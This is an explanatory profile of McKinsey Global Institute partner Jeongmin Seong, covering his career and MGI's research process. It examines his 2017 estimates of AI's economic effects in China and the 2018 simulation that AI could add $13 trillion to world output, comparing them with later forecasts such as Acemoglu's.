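# Jeongmin Seong: career, research and public views at the McKinsey Global Institute

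## Who is Jeongmin Seong, and what is his job?

Jeongmin Seong is a South Korean business researcher and a partner at the McKinsey Global Institute (MGI), the economics research arm of the consulting firm McKinsey & Company. He works in Tokyo, where he leads MGI's research on "global connections", which covers trade, cross-border investment, and how changes in either affect companies and economies. He has co-written MGI reports since 2014, at first mostly about China and later about Asia and world trade. A few deal with artificial intelligence, including a 2017 report on how AI might affect China's economy and a 2018 report that simulated its effect on world output up to 2030.

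### Tokyo or Shanghai

Jeongmin Seong is a partner at the McKinsey Global Institute (MGI), based in Tokyo. McKinsey's *Jeongmin Seong*, his profile on the firm's website, lists him in Tokyo as of November 2026. In McKinsey's *All shook up*, a 2026 podcast on foreign investment, he introduces himself as "an MGI partner based in Tokyo". However, the author note under Devesa, Seong and White's *The deeper forces shaping global trade*, an opinion article that Project Syndicate distributed to newspapers in 2026, lists him as a senior fellow in Shanghai.

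Both halves of that note are out of date, probably because Project Syndicate has kept reusing an old description. The agency had already run five of his articles between September 2018 and December 2020, and he was a senior fellow in Shanghai when the first came out. Conference and association websites also carry outdated descriptions, since nobody has much reason to correct a speaker's page once the event is over. InterAcademy Partnership's *Jeongmin Seong*, a biography on the website of a network of science academies, still lists him as a senior fellow in charge of research teams in China.

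Trade press reports still placed him in Shanghai in December 2019, and his McKinsey profile listed Tokyo by April 2025, so he moved between those dates. His papers on AI in China therefore date from his time working there.

### Career

The fullest account of his early career is Consultancy.asia's *Kang Young-hoon and Seong Jeong-min made partners at McKinsey* (2019), a trade-press report that draws on the Korea Times and gives his name in the Korean order, family name first. Seong graduated summa cum laude from Korea University with a degree in mass communications, and in 2001 he joined McKinsey's Seoul office as a business analyst, a junior consulting post. He stayed two and a half years, working on risk management, sales forces, mergers and entry into new markets. He then spent two years in China as a product marketing manager for the computer maker Dell.

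In 2007 he returned to McKinsey, this time in Shanghai. He rose to associate partner, the rank below partner, and advised consumer electronics makers, car makers and retailers. He also ran the firm's service line on growth in emerging markets. MBA Depot, an index of management writing, lists an article from this period on building brands in emerging markets under his name and those of Yuval Atsmon and Jean-Frederic Kuentz. Its advice is about word of mouth and how products look in the shop.

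He moved to MGI in 2014 as a senior fellow, a role that involves leading research teams. By 2019 he was running MGI's teams in China. That December, McKinsey elected him a partner, one of a reported 282 new partners worldwide at a firm that then had more than 2,000 partners.

McKinsey's own profile puts Dell before McKinsey and leaves out his first period in Seoul, so he seems to have joined the firm only once. The 2019 report is almost certainly right, because it gives dates and duties for the Seoul job and describes his time at McKinsey as a second stint. UNCTAD's *Mr. Jeongmin Seong*, a speaker biography from the United Nations trade and development body, gives some support by listing him as a consultant in both the Shanghai and Seoul offices. Milken Institute's *Jeongmin Seong*, a 2019 biography, correctly puts the Dell job before he joined the "McKinsey Shanghai office". McKinsey's current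 profile has nearly the same sentence without the words "Shanghai office", which makes the Dell job appear to come before all his work at McKinsey.

He also holds an MBA from Harvard Business School. McKinsey lists it without a year.

Seong's background is unusual for someone who estimates the economic effects of AI, as he has no degree in economics or computer science. He brought MGI experience of companies and consumers in China at a time when it wanted to write about Chinese technology. The longer version of McKinsey's *Jeongmin Seong* lists 49 publications from July 2014 to September 2025. Five have AI in the title, all published between April 2017 and June 2019. Most of the later publications are about Asia, trade and investment.

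### What MGI does, and who pays for it

McKinsey set MGI up in 1990. MGI calls its trademark method "micro-to-macro". Its researchers start with what is happening in particular industries and companies and build a picture of the wider economy from that, whereas academic economists who study a whole economy often start from national statistics and a model. To study AI, for example, MGI's researchers might collect examples of what the technology does in banking, retail or car making, estimate what each use is worth, and work up from there to a figure for a country.

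Christian Stadler, in *New technologies have made remote usability testing particularly affordable and easy*, gives the most useful outside account of how a project runs. (The headline belongs to some other article; a website attached it to Stadler's piece by mistake.) Writing around 2021, Stadler interviewed James Manyika, then MGI's co-chairman, along with a partner and a consultant on loan to the institute. By this account a project has three phases:

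1. The chairmen and directors decide whether a topic suits the method and whether MGI has anything new to add. This takes a few weeks of exploratory work and some conversations with outside advisers. Manyika told Stadler that the answer is quite often no.
2. An MGI partner recruits a team of McKinsey consultants, who leave their client work for the length of the project. They gather statistics and case studies from the firm's industry groups, from universities and from companies. A report may rest on some 400 cases. A separate group of econometricians (specialists in statistical modelling) helps where the work needs it.
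3. About two-thirds of the way through, the team presents to the advisory board, and the main story takes shape. Only then does the team start writing. The report makes no policy recommendations.

Stadler guessed that more than 100 consultants might work on MGI projects in some years. The firm's contacts matter as much as its manpower. When MGI wanted to measure cross-border data flows, which official trade statistics leave out, it went to the companies that run the networks. Manyika said they were comfortable handing over the numbers "because we're not the government". MGI therefore has data that other researchers lack, which also makes some of its results hard for anyone else to check.

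Seong's daily work may not have changed much when he was promoted to partner, because partners and senior fellows both lead project teams. But the McKinsey Global Institute (MGI) reserves editorial decisions for its directors and partners, so as a partner he shares responsibility for what MGI publishes. His job also includes speaking at conferences, writing for newspapers and hosting round-table discussions with executives.

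MGI states that no business, government or other institution commissions or funds its research. McKinsey's partners pay for all of it. If that is true, no client can buy a conclusion, a protection that plenty of consultancy research lacks. Anyone can read the results for free.

This doesn't settle the matter, though, because the people who pay for the research also sell advice on the subjects it covers. Stadler, who mostly admires MGI, makes the point gently. MGI's leaders brief heads of state and chief executives, and Stadler found no pressure on them to turn those briefings into business. But a company that has just learned of a problem from MGI will want help with it, and McKinsey is the obvious firm to ask. Consultants on loan to MGI also return to their client work with new expertise. And because clients find it hard to tell whether a consultant's advice worked, they rely on prestige,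 which MGI gives McKinsey a good deal of. In the 2012 American presidential campaign, for example, both Barack Obama and Mitt Romney cited the same MGI report.

Stadler's objection is about incentives, and it includes no example of a finding distorted by commercial interest. Still, a report concluding that AI will change little, or that companies can safely wait, gives an executive no reason to call McKinsey. This incentive probably affects the choice of topics and the framing of results more than the calculations. Seong's own manner is consistent with that. He ends the 2026 podcast by telling Asian companies that upheaval in trade can bring them new opportunities if they are ready, which may well be true but is also what a consultant would want them to hear. An MGI estimate is best judged by its assumptions, and the AI papers include many of theirs.

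### The people he writes with

Six colleagues recur in the work that matters here, four of them on AI and China and two on trade.

Jonathan Woetzel wrote the 2017 China papers with Seong, and later several reports on Asia. Woetzel was a director of MGI in those years. By July 2026, MGI no longer listed him among its leaders.

James Manyika, whom Stadler interviewed, has a doctorate in AI and robotics and co-authored the 2018 simulation. According to McKinsey's *James Manyika*, he became chairman emeritus of MGI in January 2022. By then he had joined Google as senior vice president of technology and society, a new post in which he reported directly to the chief executive of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

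Jacques Bughin is the first-named author of the 2018 paper. He was a director of MGI at the time and has since retired from the firm.

Michael Chui, who also co-wrote that paper, has a doctorate in computer science. He was a senior fellow when MGI began its research on automation and jobs, and worked alongside the economist Susan Lund. He continued to work on the subject after Seong had moved on to trade, and McKinsey lists *The state of AI in 2021* among Chui's publications.

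Seong's senior colleague on trade is Olivia White, a McKinsey senior partner in the San Francisco Bay Area who has also advised banks on strategy and risk. The 2026 opinion article describes White as a director of MGI. *Geometry of global trade*, the web page for MGI's trade series, listed White first among its experts in May of that year, but by July MGI's list of directors no longer included White.

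Seong now appears in public most often with his colleague Tiago Devesa, a senior fellow in Lisbon. Devesa's background is similar to Seong's. He has a first degree in economics from Porto, an MBA from London Business School and more than ten years of consulting experience in Europe, Australia and Africa, according to the World Economic Forum's *Tiago Devesa*. The two split the questions on the 2026 podcast.

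### Whose opinion is it?

Seong has co-authors on nearly everything he has published. *Global flows*, a 2022 report, has seven authors, and *Asia's future is now*, from 2019, has five. A sentence from such a report is weak evidence of Seong's own views, though people who quote MGI often write "Seong believes" on that basis.

One reason is that MGI produces its research collectively. Its directors choose the subjects, a team of consultants gathers the material, and an advisory board hears the results before anyone writes them up. Manyika told Stadler that the early work on automation also had an extra senior partner, an economist, whose role was to challenge it. The published report takes a position that the whole group could put their names to. Any one of them might privately think the headline number too high or the caveats too long, and the reader wouldn't know. MGI itself describes the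 analyses in its publications as "MGI's alone". Also, when the AI papers appeared in 2017 and 2018, Seong was a senior fellow working under directors who were his co-authors, and the author lists don't show how much he shaped those papers.

The other reason is that MGI avoids policy recommendations, so its reports leave out the questions where a person's opinions would show, such as whether governments should slow AI down or who should bear the cost when jobs are lost.

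Seong's name on a report is still some evidence of his own views, since he presumably doesn't reject the main findings and has continued to present MGI's work in public for years. Signed articles are better evidence, but they need some care, because the 2026 one is signed by three people and uses "we" throughout. Interviews are the best evidence. In the podcast, Seong uses "our view" when he says that world trade is rearranging itself rather than retreating, but "in my view" when he says that China need not fall behind just because foreign investment there has dropped.

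## What did his research say about AI in China, and what has held up?

Seong's main paper on AI in China is *Artificial intelligence: Implications for China*, from April 2017. He and his three co-authors expected AI to speed up China's economic growth and disrupt the work of hundreds of millions of people. They treated China's dependence on foreign chips as a future problem, and it became serious within about six years. They also said China lagged in fundamental research, which was fair at the time but is hard to defend now. Their view that general AI (a machine able to do any intellectual task a person can) was decades away now looks much less likely to be right than it did then.

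Seong's co-authors were Jonathan Woetzel, Qinzheng Tian and Dominic Barton, who was then the head of McKinsey. MGI first presented the work in March 2017 at the China Development Forum, an annual meeting in Beijing where foreign chief executives meet senior Chinese officials. McKinsey's *中国人工智能的未来之路* (2017) ("The road ahead for AI in China"), the Chinese text for that meeting, carries only Barton's name. The English version carries Seong's name, so it is the better basis for judging his work.

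Seong worked on the Chinese economy before turning to AI. McKinsey lists a 2015 article on Chinese innovation and a 2016 report on productivity among his publications. Productivity is also the main reason the AI paper gives for adopting the technology. China's working-age population was declining, so growth would have to come from higher output per worker.

### Data, algorithms and computing power

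Unlike ordinary software, which follows fixed instructions, a machine-learning system finds patterns in a large body of examples and adjusts to new ones without anyone rewriting the program. It needs data, algorithms and computing power, and the paper examines China's position on each.

China's strength in AI was the volume of its data. In Serebryany (2018), *Q&A With Jonathan Woetzel of McKinsey on Artificial Intelligence in China*, Woetzel said that China had about 650 million mobile internet users, two or three times the number in Europe or the United States, and that companies had "pretty free and open access" to the data those users generated. He also said that an insurer needed one national licence in China but fifty licences in the United States. According to the 2017 paper, however, the data was less useful than its volume suggested, because companies and public bodies shared little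 of it and had few common standards. Woetzel's description of the law is also out of date, since China passed a personal data protection law in 2021.

The authors judged China good at applying algorithms but weaker in fundamental research. Woetzel made a similar point to Serebryany, saying that China published many more papers than the United States or Britain, but of lower quality, and that most of its 2,000 or so degree-granting institutions were converted technical colleges. He had "no doubt that they will catch up".

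The authors did not see computing power as an immediate bottleneck, because Chinese companies could buy what they needed on the world market. But they warned that this left China dependent on foreign chips.

MGI usually avoids policy recommendations, as Manyika told Stadler, but this paper comes very close to making some. The McKinsey Global Institute lists five priorities for a Chinese AI strategy:

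- build a robust system for collecting and sharing data
- get traditional industries to adopt AI
- train more AI specialists
- prepare schools and retraining programmes for the change
- seek agreement on ethics and law, within China and internationally

The priority on traditional industries matters most for the economic argument, because Seong and his co-authors thought the larger gains depended on companies outside the internet sector, which was already investing heavily. Managers in older industries often didn't see why AI mattered to them, lacked the technical staff, or balked at the cost. Progress there seems to have been slow. McKinsey's 2022 report *The next frontier for AI in China could add $600 billion* still found high adoption mainly in finance, retail and high technology.

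In July 2017, three months after the English paper, China's State Council published a national AI plan that covered many of the same topics, including talent, data, ethics and law. There is no evidence that MGI influenced it. A plan of that size takes longer than three months to write, and others were also telling Beijing that AI was important.

### Where the 51 percent comes from

The paper is best known for its estimates that machines could take over 51 percent of the work activities in China, equal to the work of 394 million full-time employees, and that automation could add 0.8 to 1.4 percentage points to annual growth. These figures came from *A future that works*, MGI's January 2017 study of automation in 46 countries, not from new modelling of China.

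For that study, MGI's researchers divided some 800 occupations into about 2,000 activities, such as operating a machine or greeting a customer. They listed the abilities each activity requires and assessed whether already demonstrated technology could provide them. They used this to estimate the share of working time that could be automated. In China, that share was 51 percent, equivalent to 394 million full-time workers in a workforce of roughly 770 million.

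Most jobs mix activities a machine could do with others it couldn't, so the 394 million figure does not mean that many people would lose their jobs. The McKinsey Global Institute (MGI) found that under 5 percent of occupations consisted entirely of activities a machine could do. MGI's claim that China has the world's largest automation potential refers to the number of workers. Several countries, including Japan, had a higher percentage.

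It also doesn't mean that automation will happen soon. A machine that works in a laboratory still has to become a product, and the product has to be cheaper than the person it replaces, which takes longer in a country where wages are low. Regulators and customers also have to accept it. Taking these delays into account, MGI estimated that half of the work activities people did at the time would be automated by 2055, give or take 20 years. The resulting range, 2035 to 2075, is so wide that the timing was close to unknown.

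MGI's 2023 study of generative AI, the kind that writes text and makes images, brought the central date forward to 2045, with a range from 2030 to 2060. The Asia Business Daily gave a more dramatic account in *China to Automate Half of Jobs by 2030 Using AI*, reporting that McKinsey expected machines to take over more than half of Chinese jobs by 2030 and 90 percent by 2050. The newspaper probably mistook MGI's fastest scenario for its forecast, and work activities for jobs.

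The growth estimate calls for more caution than the 51 percent figure. The January study gave the same range, 0.8 to 1.4 percent a year, for productivity growth in the world as a whole, so the estimate is of little use for understanding China in particular. It is also based on the assumption that people who lose work to machines find other work and are as productive in it as before. If they stay unemployed or move to less productive jobs, such as delivering meals, much of the gain disappears.

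The Korea Times' *China's biggest weakness on AI* (2026), an opinion article, disputes that assumption. It contrasts China with South Korea and Taiwan, whose governments suppressed unions during industrialisation but delivered factory jobs and rising living standards. It argues that AI offers Chinese workers no such bargain, because it arrives when growth is slowing and many young people can no longer count on property to make them better off. The article does not measure how many jobs have been lost, but it does identify a weak point in the 2017 paper. The paper expected AI to reduce demand mainly for low- and medium-skilled workers, while the article says AI threatens educated young office workers as much as factory workers.

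### Risk and governance

The 2017 paper has a section on risks. AI systems need personal data, which threatens privacy. They can also make biased decisions. For instance, a system that a bank trains on past loans can learn the loan officers' prejudices. It is often unclear who is liable when an AI system causes harm. The authors expected AI to widen inequality by raising the pay of people with digital skills and reducing demand for other workers. They also discussed autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision.

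Their boldest suggestion was that AI might need strong international agreements, as nuclear technology did. They thought China had the ability and the opportunity to lead that cooperation, a welcome message for the Chinese officials in the room. Barton's 2017 Chinese text mentions fears of machines that humans cannot control. It also uses strong language for a management consultant at that time, describing the machine-learning tools already on sale as forerunners of future superintelligent systems.

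The nuclear comparison is only partly apt. Inspectors can count uranium and visit reactors, but anyone can copy a model's files once a developer has published them. The chips that train the largest models are easier to track, so an agreement would probably have to start there. Diplomacy has moved slowly in any case. Pekingnology, a newsletter on Chinese affairs, relayed reports in 2026 that the United States and China were preparing talks on AI safety for mid-September, the first dedicated ones since Donald Trump returned to office. Such talks fall well short of a treaty with inspectors, but they are the kind of contact the authors had in mind.

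Searches in English and Chinese, and of news coverage, found no personal statement by Seong on AI safety or on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. The closest is the 2017 section, but it is a collective text and so weak evidence of his own views. McKinsey still lists technology and innovation among the subjects he works on, after trade and capital flows.

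### Digital China and Reskilling China

Seong returned to Chinese technology in *Digital China*, a December 2017 report on how digital business was changing whole industries. AI is only part of the report. Its main finding is that digital technology could shift or create 10 to 45 percent of revenue in China by 2030, depending on the industry. The researchers looked at three ways this happens: companies cut out middlemen, sell the use of a product instead of the product itself (a ride instead of a car), or replace a physical product with a digital one. They estimated how much revenue each could affect in a handful of industries, including retail and health care.

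"Shift" covers money that moves from an old company to a new one, which leaves the economy no larger, so the figure shouldn't be read as growth. McKinsey's *Media Center*, a list of press articles by the firm's staff, gives the same range in its entry for *How China became a digital leader*, which Woetzel, Seong and Kevin Wei Wang wrote for Fortune that month. Seong was therefore at least willing to defend the estimate under his own name.

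Seong is the second of eight authors on McKinsey Global Institute's *Reskilling China* (2021). Its main finding is that automation may require up to 220 million Chinese workers, 30 percent of the workforce, to change occupation by 2030. That would be about a third of all such moves worldwide.

The number comes from MGI's model of the future of work, which simulates how automation and economic change affect demand for different kinds of labour. The team sorted Chinese workers into six groups and modelled demand for each from 2018 to 2030. In the model, demand fell by 27 percent for manufacturing workers and 28 percent for construction and farming workers. It rose by 23 percent for frontline service workers, 28 percent for skilled professionals and 46 percent for "frontier innovators", the smallest and most highly skilled group.

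The 220 million and the earlier 394 million measure different things. The 394 million adds up the parts of jobs that machines could do in principle, with no date attached. The 220 million counts people who might need a new occupation by 2030, assuming early automation. *Reskilling China* also gives a middle scenario, in which machines displace 516 billion hours of work by 2030, or 87 days per worker. That scenario assumes slower automation than the 220 million does, so quoting those two figures together mixes different scenarios.

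The report is most useful on rural migrants, and it projected that there would be 331 million of them by 2030. Machines could do 22 to 40 percent of these migrants' work. Many migrants cannot afford training, and China's household registration system, which ties public services to a person's home district, also shuts many of them out of good courses. The report proposed lifelong training, with short online courses, joint programmes between schools and companies, and a national group to run it.

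The forecast that skilled professionals would gain is the one most worth rechecking, because the model predates chatbots that can draft a contract or write a program. If the Korea Times article is right about office work, some of the people who *Reskilling China* predicted would be in demand now need retraining.

### Three judgments from 2017, seen from 2026

The judgment on computing power held up for about five years. Chinese companies could buy the same Nvidia processors as their American competitors, and bought many of them. An early warning came in 2015, when the US government stopped Intel from supplying processors for a leading Chinese supercomputer. In October 2022, the government restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. It tightened the rules a year later and has revised them several times since. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the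 Chinese AI company DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on high-end chips and had never been money.

The paper identified the danger but misjudged how soon it would matter. The word "immediate" makes its claim more defensible, and few people in early 2017 were predicting the American political decision that brought the danger about.

The controls did not stop Chinese developers from catching up with some of the leading American models. In an opinion article, *Sustaining human workforces in the AI era*, Pirie and Tang (2026) remarked in passing that DeepSeek's chatbot had matched ChatGPT by early 2025, but they gave no test results to support this. DeepSeek's own paper on its R1 model, from January 2025, partly supports the claim. It reports that R1 scored about the same in mathematics and programming as o1, one of OpenAI's best models at the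 time. DeepSeek let anyone download R1.

OpenAI was still ahead, since it had already announced a stronger model, o3. A shortage of chips would also limit how many customers a company can serve, which benchmarks don't measure. The shortage has most likely slowed Chinese developers and raised their costs without stopping them from competing.

The judgment on fundamental research has held up less well. By 2021, according to the later McKinsey report, which draws on Stanford University's AI Index, China was producing about a third of the world's AI journal papers and receiving about a third of the citations. If both shares are right, the average Chinese paper received about as many citations as the average paper worldwide. This differs from what Woetzel described in 2018, though Woetzel expected the gap to close.

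Citations are a rough guide, partly because researchers tend to cite their compatriots, and they don't show where the founding ideas came from. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, came from Google in June 2017, two months after the MGI paper. China may still produce fewer ideas that important. But its developers now publish new training methods that American laboratories study closely, so "trailing" is no longer an accurate description.

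Seong and his co-authors held a view of general AI that was ordinary for 2017. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, reported that machine-learning researchers collectively gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 45 years. The judgment by Seong and his co-authors could technically still come true, because the two decades it covered run to 2037.

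AI models in late 2026 often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved mathematical theorems that had been open for decades. Their abilities are still uneven, and people disagree about whether any of this counts as general intelligence. For Seong's work, this progress mainly affects the labour estimates. In setting its central date of 2055, MGI allowed decades for machines to learn to handle language and solve unfamiliar problems, but those abilities arrived early.

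## How did the 2018 paper reach $13 trillion, and how does the figure look now?

In September 2018, Seong and four colleagues estimated that AI could add about $13 trillion to the world's yearly output by 2030, equal to 16 percent of output at the time. They projected how fast companies might adopt AI, then added up seven kinds of gain and loss. The figure now looks too high for 2030, mainly because few companies use AI throughout their business. But the team called it an upper bound and expected most of the gain late in the 2020s, so weak early growth doesn't refute the estimate.

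Seong wrote the paper with Jacques Bughin, James Manyika, Michael Chui and Raoul Joshi. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, published a version the same month. A footnote in that version, *Assessing the Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), credits the research to Bughin, Seong and unnamed "expert members" of MGI, which is better evidence of Seong's part in the work than an author list usually gives. The ITU's secretary-general wrote a foreword, but the agency printed a disclaimer that it does not endorse the views expressed, so this is not a United Nations estimate.

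### From company surveys to an adoption curve

The team had three sources of data on AI:

- two surveys from 2017, one of about 3,000 companies and one of 1,619 executives and senior managers
- a collection of about 400 possible business uses of AI, which MGI had used to estimate what AI could be worth
- the database of work activities behind the 51 percent figure for China

The team used the surveys to estimate what makes a company take up AI and how quickly others follow. MGI's econometricians and a group at the Free University of Brussels analysed both surveys separately and reached consistent results. The team then projected that adoption would follow an S-shaped curve. Few companies use AI widely at first, because it is expensive and they have to learn how. Competitors then copy the ones that succeed, and adoption speeds up until most of the companies that will use AI already do.

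The paper covers five kinds of AI: computer vision, natural language, virtual assistants, robotic process automation (software that carries out routine office steps) and advanced machine learning. A company "adopts" AI when it invests in any one of them, even for a trial, and "fully absorbs" AI when it uses all five throughout its work. In the average simulation, companies that had adopted AI rose from 33 percent of economic activity to 70 percent by 2030, and those that had fully absorbed it rose from 3 percent to about 35 percent. Because these are shares of economic activity, large companies count for more than small ones.

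Competition between firms is a major factor in this model. In *How competition is driving AI's rapid adoption*, written for managers in Harvard Business Review, Bughin and Seong argued that AI's economic effect depends on this competition as well as on what the technology can do. Bughin had presented some of the survey evidence that June in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Wait-and-See Could Be a Costly AI Strategy*. Early adopters expected to take about half of their extra profit growth from competitors, and more than half of the companies that had not adopted AI agreed that early adopters would reduce their profits.

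These are executives' expectations, not measured results. Bughin also said it was fairly safe for banks to be slow to install cash machines, because competition over the machines was weak.

### Adding up the seven channels

The team applied the adoption curve to seven "channels" through which AI could change output. The table shows their effects in 2030 as percentages of world output at the time of the paper. It splits one channel, innovation and the sales it takes from rivals, into two lines.

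| Channel | What it covers | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | Extra equipment and staff to build and run AI | +3 |
| Substitution | Machines doing work that people did | +11 |
| Innovation | New and better products and services | +24 |
| Competition | Sales that innovators take from rivals | −17 |
| Data flows | More trade and data across borders | +2 |
| Reinvestment | Spending and investment out of the extra income | +3 |
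| **Gross effect** | | **+26** |
| Transition costs | Severance, new systems, hiring, training | −5 |
| Wider harms | Lost spending and output while people are out of work, and their benefits | −4 |
| **Net effect** | | **about +16** |

The rounded numbers leave 17 percent, but the published total is 16 percent, presumably because the team added the unrounded numbers. The paper also gives the result as an extra 1.2 percent of growth a year. That compounds to 15.4 percent over the 12 years from 2018 to 2030, or 16.8 percent over 13 years, which is consistent with the published total.

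Substitution is the largest single gain once the effect of competition is deducted. In the middle scenario of earlier MGI research, machines took over about 15 percent of the world's working hours by 2030. The 2018 simulation put that share two or three percentage points higher. The gain depends on displaced workers finding other productive work, as does the growth estimate for China.

The innovation figure is harder to defend. The team compared the cost savings from the 400 uses with the new sales they brought in, and used that ratio to scale up. It then assumed that about 70 percent of the new sales (17 out of 24) came at the expense of other companies. If the share were 50 percent, as Bughin's early adopters expected for their profits, the net gain from innovation would be 12 points instead of 7, and the final total would be about 21 percent, nearly a third higher. This is only a rough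 test, because sales and profits aren't the same thing, but it shows how much the total depends on one uncertain assumption.

The competition line also explains why investing in AI can benefit a company more than it benefits the world economy. Winning a rival's customer is worth as much to the company as finding a new one, but it adds nothing to total output.

The data-flow estimate shows how much rounding went into the smaller items. MGI expected cross-border data to add about 7 percent to output by 2030:

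1. About a third of those flows relate to online shopping. AI might account for 30 to 40 percent of that, and about half of firms would be using it. Multiplying these gives roughly 0.4 percent of output, which the authors report as 0.5.
2. The other two-thirds, with an AI share of 35 to 40 percent and the same half of firms, gives about 0.9 percent, which they report as 1.

The total should therefore be about 1.3, but the text gives 1.5 and the final sum uses 2. The difference hardly changes the final sum, though it is a reason not to treat any single line as exact.

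The paper's best feature is that it deducts the costs of the transition to AI, which many earlier estimates ignored. Bughin, Seong and their colleagues put these costs at about $7 trillion, including retraining, lost consumption during unemployment, and consulting fees. McKinsey would presumably earn some of those fees. They acknowledged that some of the costs might overlap, and that a fuller economic model would be needed to capture how the parts affect one another.

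By the paper's estimates, AI would raise productivity by 1.2 percent a year, twice the effect of information technology (0.6 percent) and more than that of industrial robots (0.4 percent) or steam engines (0.3 percent). Seong and his co-authors warned that these comparisons are loose because "AI" covers a whole family of technologies.

### Who would gain and who would lose

The same simulation predicted wide gaps between countries. The McKinsey Global Institute's *Notes from the AI frontier*, the web summary of the paper, gives net gains of 20 to 25 percent for the leading countries and 5 to 15 percent for developing ones. High wages give companies in rich countries more reason to replace workers with machines, while poorer countries can still grow by copying methods that work elsewhere. The paper treated China as a possible exception because it had a national strategy and was investing heavily.

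"Front-runners" are companies that fully absorb AI within five to seven years, or by about 2025. They could double their cash flow by 2030, with about 6 percent extra growth a year. Companies that never adopt AI, or haven't fully absorbed it by 2030, could lose around 20 percent of their cash flow. This estimated loss deserves more scrutiny than the country estimates, given McKinsey's commercial interest.

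The 2018 paper projected that jobs made up of repetitive tasks or needing few digital skills would fall from about 40 percent of employment to 30 percent, and from 33 percent of total wages to 20 percent. Jobs with varied tasks and high digital skills would rise from about 40 percent of employment to more than 50 percent. Total employment would stay flat or fall slightly. Investment in AI might add about 5 percent to employment and higher productivity about 10 percent, nearly offsetting the 17 or 18 percent of working hours that machines would take over.

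### The upper bound that got lost

The ITU version includes a box on the method and its limits. Survey answers depend on what executives understand by AI, and early movers may be overrepresented among the companies that replied. The second concern is supported by MIT Sloan Management Review's report that the 3,000 executives in the larger survey were all "AI-aware". Later adopters might move more slowly, so the authors wrote that readers should treat the result as "the upper bound of estimates of AI's economic impact" and that the numbers "should not be read as exact forecasts".

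They did say the estimate could be too low, because agile new companies could push others to adopt AI faster. They also noted that different parts of the sum use different definitions of AI, but didn't say how this affects the total. The surveys and the automation database count robots and other automation as AI, whereas the 400 uses cover only deep learning, the training of large neural networks.

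The executive summary and MGI's web summary, the two texts most people would read, omit the most important caveat, the upper bound. They attribute the result to an average level of adoption, which sounds more like a best guess.

Other writers repeated the number much as MGI had presented it. Lewis Silkin's *Notes from the AI frontier* (2018), a law firm's digest, kept the word "potentially" and mentioned the deduction of costs and the slow start. That is a fair account of the executive summary, which does not mention the upper bound.

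Comparisons with other headline numbers went wrong more easily. Wladawsky-Berger (2018), a technology blogger, wrote about MGI's paper a few weeks after covering an estimate by the accounting firm PwC that AI would raise world output by up to 14 percent, or $15.7 trillion, by 2030. MGI's percentage is higher but its dollar figure is lower, probably because the two percentages use different baselines. If $15.7 trillion is 14 percent, the baseline is about $112 trillion. That is far more than the world produced in 2018, so PwC must have used the larger economy of 2030. Against that baseline, MGI's $13 trillion is about 12 percent.

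The methods differed too. PwC's *The macroeconomic impact of artificial intelligence* (2018) used a general equilibrium model, in which prices, wages and trade adjust to one another, while MGI's sum does not include these adjustments.

### Why Acemoglu's estimate is so much lower

The best-known low estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT. In 2024 Acemoglu calculated that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, by no more than 0.71 percent over ten years. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, a draft comparison of published estimates, sets out the steps:

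1. AI could affect about 20 percent of the tasks in the American economy.
2. Companies could profitably automate 23 percent of those within ten years, which makes 4.6 percent of all tasks.
3. Automating a task saves 27 percent of its labour cost on average. Labour is only part of total cost, so the overall saving on each task is about 15 percent.
4. Multiplying 4.6 percent by 15 percent gives about 0.7 percent.

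Higher productivity also attracts investment, which raises output further. To account for this, one conversion Cunningham lists multiplies the productivity gain by 1.5, which brings Acemoglu's figure to about 1.1 percent over ten years. MGI's 1.2 percent a year compounds to nearly 13 percent over the same period, about twelve times as much.

Most of the gap comes from MGI's substitution channel, which it put at 11 percent, about 15 times Acemoglu's 0.71 percent. Two differences together account for that factor. In MGI's estimate, machines take over 17 or 18 percent of working hours, almost four times Acemoglu's 4.6 percent of tasks. MGI also got about four times as much output from each unit of work automated, because it counted nearly the whole value of the freed hours as a gain and deducted costs separately, while Acemoglu counted only the saving. MGI then added 7 points for new products,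 which Acemoglu's calculation doesn't include.

Acemoglu treats savings more carefully, since a machine that does a person's work still costs money. But the estimate of how much work AI will affect is outdated. The 23 percent comes from a study of computer vision, and the 20 percent from a 2023 study of what language models could do. Models have improved enormously since then. Leaving out new products and discoveries also makes the result too low, unless AI's only value is in making existing work cheaper.

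Some of the other estimates in Cunningham's comparison are higher than MGI's, and some are lower. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, expects AI to raise American output by 1.5 percent by 2035. Goldman Sachs expected generative AI to add nearly 1.5 percentage points a year to American productivity growth for ten years after companies adopt it widely. MGI's 2023 estimate for generative AI alone was much lower, at 0.1 to 0.6 points a year.

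The estimates aren't independent, so counting how many fall near a given number doesn't help much. The Bank for International Settlements took its assumption of 1.5 points from Goldman Sachs and one other paper. An International Monetary Fund study of Europe reused Acemoglu's method and most of the same inputs.

A 2025 model from the research group Epoch AI gives a far higher estimate than any of these. Under its standard settings, the world economy is growing by 30 percent a year by 2035. In the model, more computing power lets AI do more kinds of work, and the economy puts much of the extra output into still more computing power. Its lead author, Ege Erdil, doesn't expect the United States to average 30 percent growth over the next decade.

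MGI's model has no such loop. In it, companies adopt a set of AI tools, adoption levels off, and people keep doing the remaining work. Whether $13 trillion is too high or far too low in the long run depends mostly on whether AI stays within a limited set of tasks or comes to do nearly all of them, including research.

### What the evidence to 2026 can settle

The prediction that 70 percent of companies would adopt some AI by 2030 will probably come true, and may have already, but it was easy to get right because MGI's paper counts a single trial of one tool as adoption. Estimates of adoption depend heavily on definitions. Cunningham cites an OECD figure of under 5 percent of American firms in early 2024, and a European Central Bank figure of 75 percent of large firms in the euro area. Most firms are small, but MGI weighted companies by economic activity, so the European figure is closer to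 what it was predicting. Luoma and Hokkanen (2026), in *AI Adoption and Impact Review*, attributed some of the confusion about AI's impact to people having no time "to look behind the numbers", which also applies to adoption rates.

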